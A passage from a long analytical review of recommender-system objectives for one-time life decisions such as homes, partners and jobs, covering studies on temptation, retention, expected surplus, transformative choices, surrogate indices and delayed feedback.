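The model's two selves describe scrolling through homes or dating profiles well, but other parts of the model fit less well. In a feed, the value of a visit comes from the items, whereas someone looking for a home gains mainly from the one she ends up living in. She also can't give up as easily. If one site has most of the listings in her city, she may keep using it long after browsing has become unpleasant, so the operator might never see the collapse in use that would alert it to the problem.

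### Three repairs for content feeds

Researchers have proposed several ways for feeds to serve what users value without observing it directly. Three of them show how much such methods depend on users coming back.

The first uses the timing of return visits. In 2024, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, in *System-2 Recommenders*, started from the idea that an enjoyable but empty session may bring a user back the same evening, while a useful one makes her more likely to return for a long time. They model visits as a Hawkes process, in which each event temporarily raises the rate of later ones. The rate of visits at time t is

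rate(t) = μ + Σ [α₁β₁e^(−β₁(t − s)) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂(t − s))]

where the sum runs over all her earlier visits, each at its own time s. The constant μ is the rate at which she would visit anyway. For each earlier visit, α₁ reflects how tempting the items were and α₂ how useful they were. The model requires β₁ to be larger than β₂, so the effect of temptation fades sooner. Under some further assumptions, Agarwal and colleagues prove that enough data will separate the two effects, after which the system can rank items by usefulness alone.

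In tests on simulated data, the method recovered the true values and chose the most useful items. When temptation and usefulness conflicted even slightly, ranking by the two combined delivered little more than half as much usefulness as the method did. But the method needs an enormous amount of data. One test used 1,024 samples of 1,000 visits each, or about a million visits by one simulated user. The researchers suggest that an operator could pool the records of similar users, which would ease the problem for a video site.

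Pooling would not make the method work for a one-time decision. The model's central assumption is that a more useful session always leads to more visits. But the most useful session on a property site is the one in which the user finds her home, and after that she may not return for ten years. The method would rate that session as nearly useless to her.

The second repair compares what people choose with how they rate it afterwards. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, give each item two values for each user, its lasting benefit (enrichment) and its immediate appeal (temptation). The user picks the option with the highest weighted average of the two, and her options include activities off the platform. When she rates the item later, she puts more weight on enrichment than she did when choosing. The system can estimate both values from the difference between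 her choices and her ratings.

One of their examples is a user who might otherwise gamble online. Suppose, using invented numbers, that she gives enrichment a weight of 0.25 and temptation a weight of 0.75, and picks the option with the highest weighted sum. Gambling has an enrichment of 0 and a temptation of 80, so it scores 60. A lecture with values of 80 and 20 scores only 35, so she still gambles if the system recommends it. A popular science show with values of 60 and 70 scores 67.5, so recommending it gives her an enrichment of 60. If the system adds a cat video with values of 20 and 90, the video scores 72.5, and she watches that instead. In this model an extra recommendation can do harm, whereas a searcher who always chooses well could ignore it.

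Anwar and colleagues simulated 1,000 users over 75 rounds of choices, and their method produced more enrichment than four simpler rankings. It also did best in a test based on real film ratings from the MovieLens website. That data set doesn't record which films people saw recommended, so they simulated the recommendations, and they assumed that ratings reflected enrichment alone.

A feed can collect dozens of ratings from one person in a month, but a home buyer can give only one, perhaps years after the purchase, and few other people will ever live in the same house. This method suits degrees and large employers better, because hundreds of people take the same course or join the same company, and a university can ask its students about the course later. Even then, the ratings would mostly show what a course is like for students in general. They would provide little evidence about the tastes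 of an applicant who has never rated one.

The third repair, from *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024), needs no ratings. In the paper's model, the platform shows each user two items at a time, and the user takes one or neither. Everyone likes popular items moderately. A small share p of users value niche items at (1 − p)/p, and everyone else values them at −1. If p is one in ten, niche items are worth 9 to one user in ten and −1 to the rest, so their average value is zero. When p is small enough, the platform gets the most engagement by showing everyone two popular items, so it never learns which users value niche items.

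Besbes and colleagues propose starting with one item of each kind and dropping the niche item if the user's choices suggest she isn't interested. For a platform that gives future visits almost as much weight as the current one, this raises users' average utility by 53.4% and lowers engagement by 0.12%. For a platform that gives weight only to the current choice, the case closest to a one-time decision, utility still rises by 29.3%, but engagement falls by 10.6%.

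These figures describe the limiting case in which very few people like niche items and those who do gain enormously from them. The paper's formulas imply that in a single round, everyone else gets about 24% less from the mixed pair than from two popular items. With repeated use, this loss soon ends, because the system here drops niche items as soon as a user passes one over.

This repair can still work for life decisions, because one decision often involves looking at dozens of listings. A property site could put a houseboat among the first ten flats and stop showing houseboats if the user ignores it. However, the method assumes that people recognize what suits them when they see it, which is less likely with an unfamiliar career than with a houseboat.

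### Return visits when leaving can mean success

A customer who leaves a dating app or a job board may have found what she wanted, so her departure is less clearly a bad sign than it would be for a streaming service. Imagine two versions of a dating app with 1,000 users each. Over three months, 300 people leave the first version, 200 of them because they have met someone. Only 150 leave the second, 30 of them for that reason. Training a system on return visits would favor the second version, which retains 85% of its users rather than 70%, even though far fewer of its users left because they had met someone and slightly more gave up (120 rather than 100).

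*Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness* (Kishimoto, Takehi and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless makes retention the explicit objective for dating and recruitment platforms. They argue that a system that maximizes matches keeps recommending the most popular people, who collect more matches than they need, while many others get almost none. On a large Japanese dating platform, users with few matches in February 2025 were much less likely to log in in March, and the first few matches made the most difference.

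A method called MRet estimates each user's retention curve, which gives the probability that the user stays after receiving a certain number of matches. When someone opens the app, MRet looks for the recommendations that would most increase the chance of staying, adding the gains for that user and the people recommended. If a match would raise one person's chance from 40% to 60% and the other's from 80% to 82%, the total gain is 22 points. Finding the best possible list takes too much computation, so MRet uses an approximation that scores each candidate separately and ranks them by score.

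In simulations with invented users, MRet retained more people than match maximization did, while producing only about 70% as many matches. Kishimoto and colleagues also built a simulation from the Japanese platform's data, using 1,000 men and 1,000 women. They filled in missing match probabilities statistically and estimated the retention curves from 60,000 other records. MRet again retained the most users, followed by match maximization, which beat random ranking and a method designed to give people fair exposure. The test did not involve live users, and the people sampled had relatively many interactions, so it may have left out many of those the method is meant to help.

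The argument for using retention is sound for users who get the fewest matches. Someone who leaves an app without a single match has not found a partner there, so her departure does indicate a failure. A few more matches may help such people more than a thirtieth match would help a popular user. Shifting matches this way may also help popular users, who can answer only so many messages.

The argument weakens as matches accumulate, because more of the people who leave will have succeeded. The retention data count a user as lost if she logged in during February but not in March, whatever her reason. Suppose 60% of users stay after one match but only 50% stay after two, because some of them have become couples. MRet would score the second match as a loss of 10 percentage points and tend to give it to someone else. The curves also depend only on the number of matches, so a match that leads to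 a marriage counts the same as one that leads to an unanswered message. An operator could keep the useful part of the method by giving extra exposure only to users with hardly any matches, and by asking those who leave why.

Ute and colleagues tested something close to the first of these ideas with real users of Wantedly Visit. For four weeks in November and December 2025, they raised the ranking of candidates who had recently received fewer than three scouts and had a reasonable chance of a match. The change applied to a random half of about 6,000 recruiters. Among candidates shown to the recruiters with the new ranking, the odds of leaving were about 4% lower (p = 0.128). Total matches were 5.4% higher. Neither difference was statistically significant. Both groups of recruiters saw many of the same candidates, which made any effect harder to detect.

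In the test, users counted as having left if they didn't log in during those four weeks but had logged in during the four weeks before. A candidate who accepted a job in early November and no longer needed the site was therefore counted as a loss.

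## Writing an objective around what the person stands to gain

An operator could estimate how much a person stands to gain from each option and rank the options by that, instead of rewarding clicks, time spent or return visits. Bied and colleagues developed one such objective, expected surplus, with the French public employment service. It is the gain from taking a job over continuing to search, multiplied by the chance of getting that job.

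### Deriving the score

Suppose a job seeker comes across a vacancy. Its utility to her, U, covers everything the operator can estimate from the listing and her profile, such as the pay, the hours and the distance from home. She also has a private liking or dislike for the job, ε, which the operator can't see. If she applies, she gets the job with probability p. Applying costs her k in time and effort, a refusal costs her a further R, and continuing to search is worth v. Her expected gain from applying is

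p(U + ε − v) − (1 − p)R − k

She applies when this is positive. Dividing by p and rearranging gives the condition

U + ε > v − R + (k + R)/p

The right-hand side is her reservation utility, which is the reservation value adjusted for the risk of refusal. It rises steeply as her chances fall. If continuing to search is worth 50 and both k and R are 0.5, a job must be worth at least 59.5 to justify an application when she has a 10% chance of getting it, and at least 99.5 when she has a 2% chance.

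The surplus, Δ, is U minus the reservation utility. She applies if Δ + ε is above zero, and otherwise she moves on and loses nothing. Averaged over the private tastes that the operator can't see, the vacancy is therefore worth

score = p × E[max(Δ + ε, 0)]

Apart from the p, this has the same form as the expected gain from one more look in McCall's model.

No log records Δ, so Bied and colleagues infer it from applications. They assume that private tastes follow a logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal one. If utility is measured in units of that curve's spread, the chance that she applies is a = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)), and the average of max(Δ + ε, 0) is log(1 + e^Δ), with natural logarithms. Since 1 − a equals 1/(1 + e^Δ), that average is the same as −log(1 − a), and the score becomes

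score = p × [−log(1 − a)]

An operator can estimate both p and a from its records of applications and hires.

For a list of fixed length, the best choice is the vacancies with the highest scores, because replacing any of them with a lower-scoring one reduces the total. The proof assumes that job seekers don't become choosier when their recommendations improve. If they do, as the search model predicts, a good ranking still makes them better off, but by less, and the best order changes because they judge each job against a higher standard.

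### Three vacancies

The table applies the formula to three invented vacancies.

| Vacancy | Chance she applies (a) | Chance she gets the job if she applies (p) | Chance of a hire (p × a) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 2% | 0.6% | 0.0071 |
| B | 15% | 6% | 0.9% | 0.0098 |
| C | 5% | 10% | 0.5% | 0.0051 |

A recommender trained on applications would put A first, although 98% of applicants would be refused. Two vacancies with the same surplus attract applications at the same rate, but one with a 10% chance of success is worth five times as much as one with a 2% chance.

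Ranking by p alone puts C first, although few people want it. Ranking by utility alone puts A first again. In this model A must have the highest utility, because people apply for it most often despite having the worst chance of getting it.

Both the score and the chance of a hire, p × a, rank B first. Wantedly Visit's old formula also multiplied two chances, that of a scout message and that of a reply. It was therefore already close to the recruiter's expected surplus, though it ignored what the candidate would gain.

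The logarithm starts to matter when people are likely to apply. Suppose a fourth vacancy has a 60% chance of an application and a 1.4% chance that the application succeeds. It is slightly less likely than B to lead to a hire (0.84% against 0.9%), but it scores higher, at 0.0128. When someone is that likely to apply for a job, it is probably well above her standard, so she would gain more from getting it.

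### Two field experiments

Bied and colleagues began with two rankings of vacancies that seldom agreed. One was based on how well each vacancy matched the job seeker's stated criteria, with occupation and skills given two-thirds of the weight and her minimum wage less than 7%. The other came from a neural network trained to predict hires. In transport and logistics, which had 18,873 vacancies, the network's top-ranked vacancy was on average 2,027th by the stated criteria, and the top vacancy by the stated criteria was on average 4,403rd in the network's ranking. Among people who found work, the job they got was in the network's top 100 more than half the time, but in the top 100 by stated criteria only about 5% of the time.

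The first experiment, in March 2022, tested whether combining the two rankings would help. The researchers emailed 102,314 job seekers in the Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes region, and 18,947 took part. Each participant saw ten vacancies from a randomly assigned algorithm, either one of the original rankings or one of three mixtures. To make a mixture, the researchers took a pool of promising vacancies, kept the quarter, half or three-quarters with the best predicted chance of a hire, and reordered those by the stated criteria.

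The mixture that kept half of the pool did best on clicks and ratings. Participants clicked on 4.2% of the vacancies chosen by the stated criteria, and the mixture raised that rate by 0.64 percentage points, or about 15%. On a scale from 0 to 10, they rated the mixture's vacancies 0.24 points higher than those chosen by the stated criteria, which averaged 4.2. Bied and colleagues take this as support for combining the two rankings. But the hire predictor alone had a click rate only 0.18 percentage points below the mixture's, a difference within the margin of error. Participants applied for about one in 200 of the recommended vacancies, and just three hires followed.

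For the second experiment, in June 2023, the researchers emailed 150,000 people, of whom 30,973 took part. They kept the two original rankings and added four algorithms. The first, an application predictor, ranked vacancies by how likely the person was to apply. The second, an enriched hire predictor, used the stated criteria and the predicted applications to improve its forecasts of hires. The third mixed the enriched predictor with the stated criteria. The fourth predicted hires using gradient-boosted trees instead of a neural network, to check how much the neural network contributed.

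The table shows how each algorithm compared with the stated criteria on clicks and applications, in percentage points per recommended vacancy. It also gives the average expected surplus per vacancy, multiplied by 10,000, and compares it with the surplus from the best possible ranking. The surplus figures come from the researchers' model.

| Algorithm | Clicks | Applications | Expected surplus | Share of the best possible |
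|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated criteria | baseline | baseline | 0.32 | 24% |
| Hire predictor (boosted trees) | +1.00 | +0.22 | 0.83 | 61% |
| Hire predictor (neural network) | +0.75 | +0.09 (not significant) | 0.85 | 63% |
| Mixture | +1.14 | +0.22 | 0.99 | 73% |
| Application predictor | +1.28 | +0.38 | 1.12 | 83% |
| Enriched hire predictor | +1.17 | +0.29 | 1.22 | 91% |

The application predictor and the enriched hire predictor roughly doubled the application rate. Hires were again too rare for a reliable comparison. The mixture led to about three times as many hires per recommendation as the stated criteria, but the difference was significant only at the 10% level.

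The enriched hire predictor's expected surplus was only 9% higher than the application predictor's, and even the best possible ranking would have beaten the application predictor by only 21%. One likely reason is that job seekers already avoid hopeless applications, so predicting where they will apply partly captures their chances. By the researchers' estimates, raising the chance of success from 2% to 6% encourages people to apply about as much as a gain of 0.5 to 0.8 on the stated-criteria score, which runs from 0 to 1. Bied and colleagues warn that ranking by applications could do much worse in settings where recommendations have more influence on where people apply.

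The experiments provide little evidence for or against the logarithm in the formula. Participants applied for fewer than 1% of the recommended vacancies, and at such low rates −log(1 − a) is almost the same as a. The result therefore supports ranking by the chance of a hire almost as much as ranking by expected surplus. On a site where people apply for a third of the vacancies they see, the two rankings could differ considerably.

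### What the surplus figures rest on

The estimates of expected surplus depend on very few hires. A recommendation had roughly a one in 10,000 chance of leading to a hire, so the 309,730 recommendations in the second experiment would have produced about thirty. From these and 1,752 applications, the researchers estimated p, using the algorithms' own scores as predictors. Only the enriched hire predictor's score significantly predicted success, and the application predictor's score was the best guide to who would apply. These two algorithms therefore did well partly because their own scores were used to estimate the surplus. The large gap between them and the stated criteria is more convincing because it also appears in the number of applications people actually made.

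The paper describes the outcomes as preregistered, meaning that the researchers publicly committed to them in advance. But the public registration of the second experiment dates from September 2025, two years after data collection ended. The paper also leaves out a group in that experiment that received recommendations from the employment service's own live system, because the system's strict filters often removed too many vacancies. As a result of the filters, 15% of the system's users got no recommendations and about half got fewer than ten. *Designing Job Recommendation Algorithms for Job Seekers* (Bied, 2025) includes this group and therefore counts 160,000 invitations in the experiment.

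Every participant received recommendations, so neither experiment can show whether any of the algorithms was better than searching without recommendations. The participants were the roughly one in five people emailed who chose to click through. The model leaves out competition between people who receive the same recommendation. Both experiments were beta tests, and a larger French trial is under way.

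The most serious gap is that nobody measured how the jobs turned out, so the model reproduces any mistakes people make when they apply. This is another case of the inversion problem. If people who took vacancy C gained twice as much as the formula assumes, its correct score would be 0.0103 instead of 0.0051, which would put it ahead of B.

### Willingness to pay and regret

*Welfare-Optimized Recommender Systems* (Heymann, Vasile and Rohde, 2022) builds welfare into the objective for online shopping. It measures the buyer's gain as the most she would pay for an item minus its price, then adds the seller's revenue. That revenue is the price, so the price cancels out and the total is the most the buyer would pay.

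That objective can work against a home buyer. Suppose she would pay up to 400,000 for a house priced at 380,000, and up to 350,000 for a flat priced at 300,000. The house would leave her 20,000 better off and the flat 50,000, but the combined objective favors the house, because 400,000 is more than 350,000. The researchers, who work for the advertising company Criteo, say they want to enlarge the total rather than serve one side. An operator that claims to act for the buyer should leave out the seller's revenue. Willingness to pay also depends on wealth, and it makes no sense as a way to compare possible husbands.

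Unlike the French score, the measure used by Heymann and colleagues counts only the difference a recommendation makes to the buyer's decision, given the items she already knows about. A site therefore adds nothing by showing her a home she found last week, however well it suits her. Heymann and colleagues tested the method only on synthetic data, because no real data set records what people would have been willing to pay.

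An objective can also tell the system when to say nothing. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, studied recommendations for outings such as meals, concerts and museum visits, where people pay for the journey whether or not they enjoy themselves. They define regret as

regret = value of the best available outing − value of the recommended outing

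with travel costs already subtracted from both. The system makes a recommendation only if its expected regret is below a set limit. A second rule requires instead that the outing be likely enough to be worth the journey.

Regret here means a calculated shortfall, not how the traveller feels. The value of the best outing is the same whatever the system recommends, so ranking by lowest expected regret gives the same order as ranking by highest expected value, and only the limit adds something new. The system estimates regret from its own list of candidates, so if the best home in a city were missing from a site's listings, the calculated regret would not include the loss from missing it.

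In a simulation with 250 artificial travellers, an ordinary recommender based on signals such as ratings and popularity raised the average value of a trip from 0.052 to 0.089. Adding the regret limit raised it to 0.242, and a recommender that knew everyone's tastes perfectly reached 0.377. On the paper's own figures, the limit closed 53% of the gap between the ordinary recommender and the perfect one, although the paper reports two-thirds. The share of trips not worth making fell from 37% to 23%. A loose limit that removed only the worst candidates worked best. Under stricter limits, the system so often recommended nothing that travellers fell back on their own choices, which were worse on average.

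The travel study and the French study make different assumptions about how much people can judge before they choose. In the French model, a bad recommendation does no harm because the job seeker recognizes it and moves on. The simulated travellers learn how good an outing is only after they have paid to get there. A home buyer falls between the two, because a viewing reveals only part of what matters to her. The more she has to discover afterwards, the stronger the case for a site to tell her when nothing on the market is likely to beat her present home. But the simulated travel system learned to make that judgement from 59 days of feedback on each traveller's outings, and a home buyer provides nothing comparable.

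### The person before she chooses

Each of these objectives needs a number for how good an option is for the person, and that number depends on when she is asked. The French score uses her judgement before she chooses, as revealed by her applications. An operator can observe this judgement in time to use it, and using it respects her authority over her own life. *Behavioral welfare economics* argues for a working presumption in favor of people's own choices because outsiders should be humble about how much they know.

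But she may be wrong about the facts. She might apply for a job without knowing that half the staff left last year. One correction is to ask what she would choose if she were fully informed and thinking clearly. Thaler and Sunstein used a standard of this kind, often called purified preferences, to judge whether a nudge helps people. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, objects that it conflicts with a central finding of behavioral economics, that people don't have a stable ranking of the alternatives. If so, removing the errors from someone's choices may not reveal a single set of true preferences.

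The objection matters less for some features of a choice than for others. Nearly everyone who learns that a flat is damp will think less of it, so an operator can safely use that information on the buyer's behalf. But there may be no definite answer to whether she would prefer a quiet village or a busy city if she knew everything about both.

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that for some choices nobody can be fully informed in advance. *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (Paul, 2015) considers a couple who try to decide whether to have a child by imagining what it would be like. Paul compares them to Mary, a scientist in a thought experiment by Frank Jackson, who knows all the science of color but has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room. When Mary first sees something red, she learns what seeing red is like, which she couldn't have learned from a book. Paul adds that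 until then Mary can't know whether she will find it joyful or frightening, so she can't put a value on leaving the room.

Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if people can learn what it is like only by having it, and personally transformative if it also changes them deeply, perhaps by replacing their core preferences. In her view, having a first child is both for most parents. In standard decision theory, people choose by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability. Paul allows rough estimates of these values, but she argues that would-be parents can't make even rough ones by imagining the experience. She concludes that choosing this way isn't rational, whatever they decide. Her argument doesn't rule out choosing on other grounds.

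*Expecting the Unexpected* replies that new experiences usually resemble old ones in part, often enough for people to judge how desirable the new ones are likely to be. Someone who has spent a month looking after a baby nephew knows something about the broken sleep and affection that come with being a parent. *Models of Transformative Decision-Making* formalizes this intuition with a model in which people can rationally decide to try something new, though some such decisions are harder than others. Most of the choices on a job board are among the easier ones. A warehouse worker can predict quite well what working at another warehouse would be like, but much less well what working as a nurse would be like.

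Other people's experience could also help. Ullmann-Margalit (2006), in *Big Decisions*, points out that marrying is rare in any one life but very common in the population. An operator that followed thousands of new nurses could tell an applicant how many were glad they made the move. Paul has replied to this kind of suggestion that experiences vary widely, so a particular person can't learn from evidence about groups how she will respond. This is a fair warning about averages, but a recommender can narrow the group to people who resemble the applicant. To rank jobs, it needs to predict how much she will value them, which it could do without conveying what they feel like.

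### The person she becomes

Better prediction doesn't settle what to do when the choice changes what the person wants. The Israeli philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit thought that ordinary decision theory works only for medium-sized decisions. According to an account of her work (Oxford University Press, 2021), it would be a mistake to deliberate at all over a small decision, such as which of several identical boxes of corn flakes to take from a shelf. Large decisions include what she called opting, in which a person knowingly makes an irreversible choice that will transform them, and the option they rejected continues to trouble them.

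Ullmann-Margalit describes a man who hesitated to have children because all his friends had become boring when they had theirs. Eventually he had a child, became just as boring, and was happy. His later self approved of a change that his earlier self had not wanted. She asks whether he chose rightly, and from which self's point of view anyone could judge.

Sunstein (2017) observes in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* that in some cases people would be content with whichever outcome they were nudged towards, because the nudge shapes what they come to prefer. This complicates the natural solution for an operator, which is to use the later judgement and ask people in five years whether they are glad. Paul and Sunstein (2025) conclude in *As Judged by Themselves* that this test has no unique answer for transformative choices. They think a direct comparison of welfare might settle the matter,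 though they acknowledge serious doubts about whether the two lives can be compared.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman now values a career in the city at 70 and one in a village at 50. If she goes to the city, she will come to value that life at 75 and the village at 45. If she goes to the village, she will come to value it at 85 and the city at 40. She prefers the city now, but she will be glad of her choice either way. An operator that maximized later satisfaction would send her to the village, against her present wishes, because she would be more satisfied there once it had changed her.

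In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2023) looks for a better test than later approval. He draws on his own theory of big decisions, in which a person combines the utilities of her different selves. If her present and later selves count equally, the city scores 72.5 and the village 67.5. If her present self has a weight of one quarter, the village scores 76.25 and the city 73.75. The answer switches when the present self's weight falls below one third, and an operator can't determine the right weight from its data. The sum also assumes that a score of 85 from one self means the same as 85 from the other.

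Chang argues in *Transformative Choices* that Paul's and Ullmann-Margalit's examples, in which a consequence of a choice transforms the person, pose no difficulty for standard theories of rational choice. She distinguishes them from cases in which the choice itself transforms the person, as committing to a career might. If she is right about the second kind, an operator can't find out the person's preference beforehand, because the person settles part of it by choosing.

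An operator could separate mistakes from changes of mind by asking people what matters to them when they apply for a job and again a year after they start. If someone still cares most about regular hours but rates the job badly because the hours are irregular, she was misinformed, and the system should rank similar jobs lower for people like her. If she took the job for the money and now loves it for the colleagues, her values may have changed. Her later rating is then weak evidence about what the next applicant should do, and it would be better to tell applicants that people often change in this way than to adjust the ranking for it without telling them. An objective based only on later satisfaction would also reward the system for steering people towards whatever makes them easiest to satisfy.

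The difficulty is smaller when a big decision can be divided into small ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* notes that love changes people little by little, and that having coffee with a new acquaintance transforms nobody. A dating app recommends only the coffee, and a user can judge reasonably well now whether she wants that. Each later meeting tells her more about the other person and about what she wants. A job board could likewise give extra weight to jobs that offer a trial period, and a property site could suggest renting in a village for six months before buying there.

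## Finding early measures that stand in for outcomes years away

A job board that ranks vacancies by whether people will still be glad they took the job after three years can't wait that long to learn whether a new ranking works. Cancer researchers have a similar problem because survival takes years to observe, so they often judge a drug by whether it shrinks tumors. Statisticians call tumor size a surrogate, meaning an early measure used to predict an outcome years away.

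### Building a surrogate index

A single early measure seldom captures everything that matters, so Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several into one prediction. A job board that used their method would start with past users whose late outcome it knows. It would also need early measures for these people, such as whether they were still in the job after six months and whether their hours were regular. From these records it learns the average late outcome Y for people with a given set of early measures S and background characteristics X. That average is the surrogate index:

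index(S, X) = E[Y | S, X]

The board then randomly gives new users either the old ranking or the new one. After six months it calculates the index for each of them and estimates the new ranking's effect on the late outcome:

effect = average index with the new ranking − average index with the old ranking

In the simplest version, the board multiplies the change in each early measure by that measure's weight in the old data and adds the results. As an invented example, suppose past users who were still in the job at six months were 30 percentage points more likely to be glad of it after three years, and regular hours added 10 points. If the new ranking raises the share still in the job by 5 points and the share with regular hours by 8 points, the predicted gain is 0.3 × 5 + 0.1 × 8 = 2.3 points. The board could also train its ranking model to predict the index instead of clicks or applications.

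For this to work, the people who get the two rankings must be alike at the start, which random assignment ensures. The early measures must also capture the ranking's whole effect on the late outcome, so that two people with the same background and the same results over the first six months have the same prospects, whichever ranking they saw. Athey and colleagues call this surrogacy. They also require comparability, meaning that the same early measures predict the same late outcome now as they did in the old data. The board can't test surrogacy or comparability until it has late outcomes for people in the experiment.

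Surrogacy is often doubtful. For example, smaller school classes may raise adult earnings through skills that test scores miss. Hidden traits can also make surrogacy fail, as *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains. Patient people may be more likely both to stay in a job for six months and to be content after three years. The old data would then exaggerate how much staying six months helps, and an employer who paid a bonus at six months could raise the index without making anyone more content later. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) develops a version of the method for such hidden traits.

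### Nine years of job training in California

Athey and colleagues tested the index on GAIN, a California program from the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. The original researchers had randomly assigned people to the program or a control group and followed them for nine years. In Riverside, the program raised the average quarterly employment rate by 6.4 percentage points over the nine years. Athey and colleagues set this result aside and tried to predict it. They learned the index from 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, then applied it to early data on employment, earnings and welfare payments for 5,445 people in Riverside.

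| Quarters of early data | Average gain in employment so far (points) | Nine-year gain predicted by the index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 8.7 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 11.0 | 4.7 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

With six quarters of data, the index was close to the true nine-year average gain of 6.4 points. Assuming that the early gain would last would have given 11.7 points, which is too high because the program's effect faded. The nine-year average includes those six quarters, so part of what the index predicted had already been observed. But over the remaining seven and a half years, the program raised employment by about 5.3 points, and the index implies about 5.0.

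With only one quarter of data, the index missed most of the gain. Athey and colleagues used the nine-year outcomes to check why. Among people with the same first-quarter record, employment over the nine years was still 5.2 points higher for those in the program, so the early measures captured little of the effect. With six quarters of data, this gap shrank to 0.4 points.

The comparability assumption failed its test even at six quarters. Employment ended up about 1.1 points lower for people in Riverside than for people elsewhere with the same early record. This did little damage here, probably because an error that affects the program and control groups equally cancels out when you subtract one group's average from the other's.

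These checks were possible only because nine years had passed. Without assuming surrogacy, the six-quarter data were consistent with any effect from a loss of 18.6 points to a gain of 12.4. All four sites also ran versions of the same program in the same state, which made the old data unusually relevant. Athey and colleagues hope researchers will build a library of indices that have matched real long-term results. A job board could use such a library for employment and pay, but a dating app would have to develop its own indices.

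### An index that gets the direction wrong

Suppose a dating app's records show that half of the couples who were still together three months after meeting stayed together for at least five years. The app tests a new ranking and finds that 50% of the couples it introduces reach three months, up from 40% under the old ranking. An index based on three-month survival predicts that five-year survival will rise from 40% × 50% = 20% to 50% × 50% = 25%. But only 35% of the three-month couples introduced by the new ranking will last five years, so five-year survival will actually fall to 50% × 35% = 17.5%.

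This could happen if the new ranking favored pairs who enjoy the same nights out and gave less weight to whether both want children. The index would then fail even if the app's records were accurate and its experiment fair, because a couple's prospects at three months would depend on which ranking introduced them.

The new ranking can't have caused the whole fall just by adding weak couples to the ones who would have met anyway. Of every 100 couples introduced, the old ranking produced 40 who reached three months and 20 who lasted. If the new ranking had kept those 40 and added 10 who all split up later, 20 couples would still have lasted. Only 17.5 do, so it must also have displaced or harmed some couples who would have stayed together.

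A later measure might reveal the problem. Suppose that under the old ranking 24 couples in every 100 reached one year, and five-sixths of those lasted five years. If the new ranking produces only 21 one-year couples and the same fraction last, an index based on one-year survival correctly predicts that 17.5% of couples will last five years, but the result arrives nine months later. If couples instead split up in the third year over whether to have children, the one-year index would be wrong too. Asking couples about children at three months would be quicker, but only if the designers had thought to include the question.

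*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most participants thought that the short-run and long-run effects of a change to a platform usually go in the same direction. In 200 tests at Netflix, a decision made after two weeks would have matched one made after two months 95% of the time. In one exception, Facebook weakened its ranking penalties for clickbait and similar material for some users, and their activity was higher after a month but lower after two years.

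This record is limited evidence that early measures would work for life decisions. It mostly concerns how much people use a platform over weeks or months, and an early version of that outcome is easy to observe. The participants said that early measures may predict poorly for infrequent, one-time events. They also warned that an index learned from one type of change can mislead when applied to another, and that an index can stop predicting the outcome once operators try to raise it directly. For example, a site that finds that activity after seven days predicts activity after sixty might send everyone a notification on the seventh day. Similarly, a dating app could increase the share of couples still together at three months by offering them a free dinner at that point.

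*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) gives a more encouraging example from business. After the first month, estimates from a surrogate index were indistinguishable from estimates based on actual revenue from customers over 18 months. Targeting customers by early revenue alone did not detectably improve on the company's existing practice. Weighting early measures by what they predict can therefore matter a good deal, but learning the weights still requires waiting 18 months for the outcomes.

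### Training while most results are pending

Even an operator that records late outcomes will always have many users whose outcomes are still unknown. If a couple met fourteen months ago and are still together, the operator knows the relationship has lasted at least fourteen months, but not whether it will last five years. Statisticians call such a record censored. Throwing it away wastes information, and counting it as a failure biases the model against recent recommendations.

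Advertisers face a shorter version of this delay, since people may buy something weeks after clicking on an advertisement. *Multi-Head Online Learning for Delayed Feedback Modeling* (2022) reports that in a data set from Criteo, 58.7% of purchases and other responses came on the first day and the rest over the following weeks. Waiting 30 days for complete results leaves a model out of date, but training it sooner introduces bias if every click without a response yet is counted as a failure.

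Olivier Chapelle's *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014) deals with this by training two models together. One predicts the probability p that a person will ever respond, and the other predicts how long a response takes. If delays follow an exponential distribution with rate λ, the chance that someone who has not responded after t days will still do so is

p × e^(−λt) / [1 − p + p × e^(−λt)]

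The top of the fraction is the chance of a response that comes later than t, and the bottom adds the chance of no response at all. Suppose 30% of the people who save a listing on a property site eventually buy a home, after 60 days on average. Someone who hasn't bought after 30 days still has a 21% chance of buying, but after 180 days the chance is only 2%. Training therefore treats the recent case as largely undecided and the old one as almost certainly a failure. *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (2019) explains that the operator then keeps the model of p and discards the model of delays, which closely resembles the survival models that medical statisticians use.

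An operator could use survival methods to estimate five-year outcomes without following any one group for five years. It would measure the share of couples introduced this year who reach three months, then multiply that by the share of three-month couples who last, measured among couples introduced five years ago. For the ranking in the dating example, this gives 50% × 50% = 25%, the same wrong answer as the index. The calculation combines the new ranking's early results with the old ranking's later ones, so like the index, it is reliable only if the two sets of couples are comparable.

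### Sixty days at Spotify

Spotify uses partial results to recommend podcasts. In *Impatient Bandits*, Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025) wanted to find new shows that people would keep listening to for 60 days, without waiting 60 days for the results. A bandit is an algorithm that learns by trying options and shifting towards the ones that do well.

For older shows, Spotify has a complete record of the days on which each listener came back. Zhang and colleagues used these records to learn how listening in the first days relates to listening later. For a new show, their method starts from what was learned from the older shows and revises its estimate as each day's data arrive. It also tracks how uncertain the estimate is, so a few enthusiastic listeners on the first day aren't treated as conclusive.

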